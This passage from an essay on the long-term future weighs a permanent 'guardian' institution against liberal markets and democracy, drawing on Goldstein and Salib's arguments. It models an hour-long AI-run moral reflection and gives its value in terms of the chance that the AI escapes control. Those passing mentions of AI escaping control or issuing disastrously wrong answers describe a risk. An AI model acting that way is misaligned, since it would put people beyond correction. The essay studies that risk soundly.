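Those institutions leave most of the acts on a guardian's list unblocked until a legislature chooses to ban them. A government can prohibit the release of an AI system that might escape control, but it can't enforce the ban abroad, and a court can punish the developers only if it survives the release. Voters can't correct a mistake they don't survive, and they can't bring back a probe that has already been launched.

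Goldstein and Salib expect trade, substitutes and the breaking up of monopolies to erode any early lead in space. In an interview with Forethought, they add that new entrants could always collect more energy, and suggest that auctioning property in space might work better than giving everyone an equal share. They also propose legal rights and duties for AI agents that have their own goals, to give those agents a reason to behave well. These measures could make people and AI systems less likely to want to do something irreversible, but they wouldn't stop anyone determined to do it.

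Their more radical answer is that lock-in may matter less than its critics suppose. Markets can serve people's preferences even if those people are selfish and never become wiser. So a future with fixed values could still be very good, as long as markets keep working and democracies govern them well. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on measuring welfare by whether people get what they want. If welfare is something else, such as pleasure or friendship, a society could satisfy everyone's fixed preferences forever and still miss most of what matters.

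This reasoning gives little support for a permanent guardian. Goldstein and Salib strongly favour futures with far more people, all much richer than people are today, so they would presumably give a low *K* to a guardian that kept everyone in the solar system.

A liberal society that never creates a guardian could also lose its freedom permanently. In a democracy, rulers need so many supporters that providing public goods such as roads and schools is cheaper than bribing each supporter separately. Goldstein and Salib discuss how AI could make autocracy more competitive by supplying loyal officials and soldiers, so that a ruler no longer needs human supporters. In *Liberalism Forever*, they point out that democracy may work very differently if the government owns one dominant AI system than if many people own systems of similar quality.

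The historical evidence is somewhat encouraging. Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis, but wages rose and governments built welfare states that nobody could have designed in advance. Those societies had time to make mistakes and try again, so their history is much weaker evidence of how they would cope with a mistake that allowed no second attempt.

### A reflection that takes an hour

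The very short reflection that Stocker considered would hardly need a guardian. Goldstein and Salib discuss a version in which a superintelligent AI completes the reflection in an hour, doing as much thinking as people could do in millions of years.

The model can include Stocker's objection that people would first have to build the machine. Suppose building it takes ten years, during which the danger from other sources is 0.5% a year. Let *m* be the chance that the AI escapes control or that people act on a disastrously wrong answer. The short reflection is then worth about 0.95(1 − *m*), which beats the 0.75 from founding a guardian now if *m* is below about 21%. People who think the AI would be safe would put *m* well below that. Dai would presumably put it much higher, since he thinks people aren't competent to build or supervise such a system.

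It would also be hard to tell whether the answer was right. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued that small changes in a process of reflection could lead to very different conclusions. Someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern may judge both differently from someone who reads them in the other order. People could test for this by running the AI's reflection a thousand times, with the material in a different order each time. Nobody should act on any single run if the runs disagreed. Agreement would be somewhat reassuring, but all the runs might share a mistake from the AI's training.

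People then have to decide what to do with the answer. If people must obey it, Goldstein and Salib consider the arrangement illiberal, and whoever enforces it would need about as much power as a guardian. If the AI may only argue for its conclusions in public, they doubt it would change much, because people might not accept ideas very different from their own. They would rather extend the vote to AI systems with values of their own than hand decisions to one system.

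An AI restricted to persuasion could still be useful. It might find arguments in an hour that philosophers would have needed centuries to discover, and people could spend the next few decades considering them. But during those decades, any group that had already made up its mind could launch a probe.
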